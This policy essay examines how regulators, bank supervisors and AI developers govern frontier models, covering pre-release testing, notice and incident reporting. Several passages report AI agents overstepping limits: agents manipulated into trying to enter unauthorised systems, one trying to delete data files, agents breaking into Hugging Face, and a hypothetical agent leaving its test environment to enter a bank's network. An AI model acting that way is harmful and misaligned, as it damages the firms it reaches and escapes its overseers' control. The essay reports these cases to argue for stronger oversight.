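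At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $67 billion a year, the maximum European fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, while a Californian penalty of $1 million would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A developer could incur several Californian penalties at once, but the state would need to prove about 2,000 violations to match the European maximum.

California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. The state can enforce a precise promise, such as pausing at a certain threshold, much more easily than a statement that the developer "may consider" a pause. The rule could therefore encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found wording like "may consider" in most of the policies they scored.

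### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. These measures could in principle cover training and internal use, since an auditor does not have to wait for a release. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed it.

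Congress had not settled on a national law by then. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on AI and security, two members of Congress released a draft bill and OpenAI published its own blueprint. OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state rules. The federal government, by contrast, had actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it feared the effect on development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. State duties could therefore become national ones or disappear, and a developer's lawyers have to prepare for both.

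### What supervisors expect of banks

The broadest guidance for financial firms comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published its final sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 practices, four on governing AI across the firm and eight on managing each use of it. A bank should assess the risks of an AI application before deploying it and throughout its use, test and monitor it, and manage its dependence on outside suppliers.

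The practices are not binding, but in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the June draft to influence supervisors in many countries. Examiners may ask a bank that ignores the practices to explain why.

Between June and October, the FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents. It now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also withdrew its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

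A bank can tell a new employee to "pay the supplier" and rely on the employee to know what that excludes, but it has to write the exclusions into an agent's permissions. In one case in the final report, a large life insurer's testers manipulated agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the FSB expects an agent's abilities to change when it gets new tools or prompts, as happened with the hypothetical payment agent.

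The FSB wrote the 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, so they are of limited use against other dangers, such as an attack on a bank with a model it has never used. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not develop the June draft to address risks from frontier models, though some of the practices would help.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November. It covers what an AI system may do, what happens if it goes wrong, which controls limit it, who oversees it, how the bank would recover, and how the bank knows the controls work. According to the National Law Review, the framework creates no new enforceable standards and does not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A simple agent that can start payments may worry an examiner more than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

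The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who watches the system and can intervene. It also warns that approval means little if the reviewer lacks the knowledge, time or authority to say no. If one employee had to approve all 1,000 of the hypothetical agent's daily payments in a seven-hour day, they would have about 25 seconds for each. Referring only the 40 payments with unfamiliar account numbers would leave more than ten minutes for each. The OCC also wants banks to consider whether their suppliers must give advance notice of material changes to a model. Advance notice could have prevented the losses from the June update, provided the bank had enough bargaining power to get it written into the contract.

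An examiner's framework can still have legal consequences. If an examiner finds a serious weakness, the bank may receive a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand to correct it. An "unsafe or unsound" practice can lead to an enforceable order. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation redefined "unsafe or unsound" in a joint rule on 27 August, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-41* (2026). The November framework also filled a gap in the agencies' April guidance on models, which excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

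The European Central Bank (ECB) moved faster on attacks from outside. It asked euro-area banks to present plans by 31 October for handling the increased threat from new models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability Posed By New AI Models*. The ECB supervises the largest of these banks directly and can impose binding requirements if a plan is weak. Canada's bank supervisor published a bulletin in April that named Claude Mythos Preview. The bulletin relied on existing guidelines for technology, operational and supplier risk, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Existing rules let a supervisor respond to a particular model within weeks, but only by asking more of the banks.

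Banks that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness will have to meet extra requirements under the EU AI Act from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026.

### Suppliers that many banks share

Financial authorities have some direct power over technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks and lets European authorities designate suppliers as critical. The authorities can then inspect those suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

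The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore has a supervised supplier between it and Anthropic. The authorities can ask how Amazon would keep the service running, but they would learn little from this about how Anthropic trained the model.

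UK rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 and apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then give the supplier directions and, in serious cases, restrict the services it can provide to financial firms. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets banking agencies examine some companies that perform services for banks.

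All these powers depend on a company's role as a supplier, so they suit outages, faulty updates and weak contracts. They don't help with a model that few banks use but many criminals do, because such a model could endanger the whole financial system even if its developer didn't qualify as a critical supplier. Designating a developer would bring its services to banks under supervision, but it wouldn't give the authorities a say in whether the developer releases a new model to everyone else.

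### Bailey's claim about missing protocols

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and heads the Bank of England, wrote in a letter to the G20 dated 28 August 2026 that many jurisdictions lack protocols for the "development, release, and deployment" of advanced frontier models. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interpreted the letter as a call to require adequate testing and security from developers before release, so that banks would no longer have to contain most of the risk afterwards.

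OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the date on the letter, is a good test of the claim. The company had warned on 7 August that the model might be rated Critical, so anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to delay the release had 27 days to do so.

| Who | Could it have delayed Astra? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for as long as it chose |
| US federal government | Probably, through export controls or informal pressure |
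| European Commission | In the EU, if it had gathered evidence and acted quickly |
| California | It could demand reports and penalise breaches, but SB 53 gave it no veto |
| New York | No, because the RAISE Act was not yet in force |
| AISI | No, it could only test and advise |
| Bank supervisors | They could limit banks' use of Astra, not its release |

The June export-control order against Anthropic shows that the federal government could intervene, but not that it had a set procedure for doing so. The order came after the release, and there was no published test that Anthropic could have met beforehand. A foreign bank supervisor could not take part in such a decision or rely on it.

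The Commission had a more formal route, having gained the power to enforce the Act five days before OpenAI's warning. It could evaluate a model and demand that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the Act doesn't require approval before release, so the Commission would have had to establish the danger and justify a restriction in less than four weeks, during the summer holidays, when OpenAI had not finished its own assessment. Even then, the restriction would have covered only the EU, and attackers elsewhere could still have used Astra against European banks.

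DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an even harder case for outside authorities. By the rough estimate given earlier, its training compute was about 3% below the European threshold and about 90% below California's. The Commission could have designated the model anyway, but a withdrawal order after publication could not have recalled the weights. Only DeepSeek and the Chinese government were well placed to stop the release.

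Bailey's claim is therefore largely right, although governments are not powerless. The EU has written rules but no approval step. The United States has shown that it can stop a model at short notice, but it has no predictable procedure for doing so, and the UK has some of the best testers but cannot make a developer wait for their results. Bank supervisors can act quickly against banks, which gives them a reason to keep adding requirements for banks even when the danger begins with a developer.

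In its letter, the FSB (2026) said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", but it did not set out a release protocol of its own. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that this work covers how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence and how they can recover from severe disruption. Both are matters for banks, so a release protocol would have to come from governments.

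### Joint testing before release

In joint testing, government institutes in several countries would examine a model before its release, share the results and perhaps recommend safeguards or a delay. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits in organising model evaluations and incident monitoring internationally, and lower or mixed benefits in doing so for data privacy and chip distribution. This conclusion is reasonable for hacking, because widely used software has the same flaws in every country. Including China, as Bailey wants, would make joint testing more useful but much harder to arrange, since each side could learn how to attack the other.

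The institutes can run difficult tests such as AISI's Zero Energy range within days if they keep them ready, and most of the added time goes on studying the records. A wait of three or four weeks for models near a Critical threshold would be short compared with the months OpenAI and Anthropic spent on some restricted releases, which weakens the objection that testing causes delay. The wait would still be expensive for a developer whose rivals didn't face it, so the rule would need to cover those rivals too.

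Duplicated authority could do more damage. Suppose five countries each test a safe model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Having more reviewers also makes it more likely that a dangerous model is caught, but it helps less if they all use the same tests and miss the same things. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests a compromise in which the UK would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. One country could then lead the tests of each model, while the others reserved their vetoes for serious danger. This would work badly if a government trusted its own companies too much, so the other countries would need to see the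 evidence as well as the conclusion.

Supervisors are limited by their lack of expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* observes that many UK regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. But a bank supervisor doesn't need to test whether a model can break into a hardened network if AISI can do it. The supervisor contributes knowledge of which payment systems have no substitute and how long each could stay offline. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into a regulator with powers to enforce safety standards. AISI would then have both expertise and authority, though developers might share less with a tester that could penalise them.

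### Notice to financial authorities

A modest alternative is to require developers to tell financial authorities before releasing a model with strong hacking skills. The notice could give the release date, a summary of the test results, who will get access and which safeguards will apply. This requirement would not need to delay the release.

OpenAI's public warning about Astra shows how much banks could do with such notice. Under the repair formula used for staged release, a bank that takes 60 days on average to fix a flaw would repair about 36% of its known flaws in 27 days, and one that takes 180 days would repair only 14%. Notice also doesn't reveal flaws the bank has yet to find. It is mainly useful for preparation, such as adding night staff, postponing a risky system change or restricting access to a program that the bank cannot repair in time. To prepare in these ways, banks would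 need to know the release date, which OpenAI's August warning did not give.

The main objection is that notices could leak. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak would be about 21%. An early leak could move share prices or reveal to attackers when to expect a new tool, but it would not give them the tool. A notice that described a particular unpatched flaw would be much more dangerous, so developers should send such details only to the software's owner and the few people who can protect it. Supervisors already know that their files can be a target, and in July 2026 the US banking agencies issued a *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations*.

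The developer would also need to know whom to tell. If it had to notify every bank supervisor separately, it would send dozens of documents in different formats. New York's new office could become one point of contact in the United States because it sits inside a financial supervisor. But it will receive reports under a state law and has no duty to serve banks in Frankfurt or Seoul.

### Incident reports that reach both sides

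Incident reporting avoids most of the cost of a delay because it begins after something has gone wrong. The law already requires much of it, but the reports go to different places at different speeds:

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firm | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | Its financial supervisor |
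| EU Code of Practice | Developer that signed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developer | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If the deadlines ran from that date, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, and California's 15-day rule would have required one by 4 August. California's rule may not have applied, however, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent entered a bank's network without copying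 anything or hurting anyone, its developer might conclude that it did not have to report the incident.

The bank's staff would see only an intrusion from an unfamiliar address, and would report it to the bank's supervisor if it was serious enough. The developer might see that an agent had left its test environment but not know which networks it had reached. If the bank's supervisor and the developer's regulator exchanged reports, they could match the times and addresses. The bank would then learn that it was not dealing with a criminal who still held its data, and the developer could find other victims.

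For this to work, developers would have to report unauthorised access to outside systems even when it caused no visible harm, including access during training and tests. They would send more reports, many of them minor. A common form could save them from writing a separate report for each authority, and officials could keep technical details confidential until the victims had repaired their systems. New York can try part of this from January, because the department that receives developers' reports also supervises banks.
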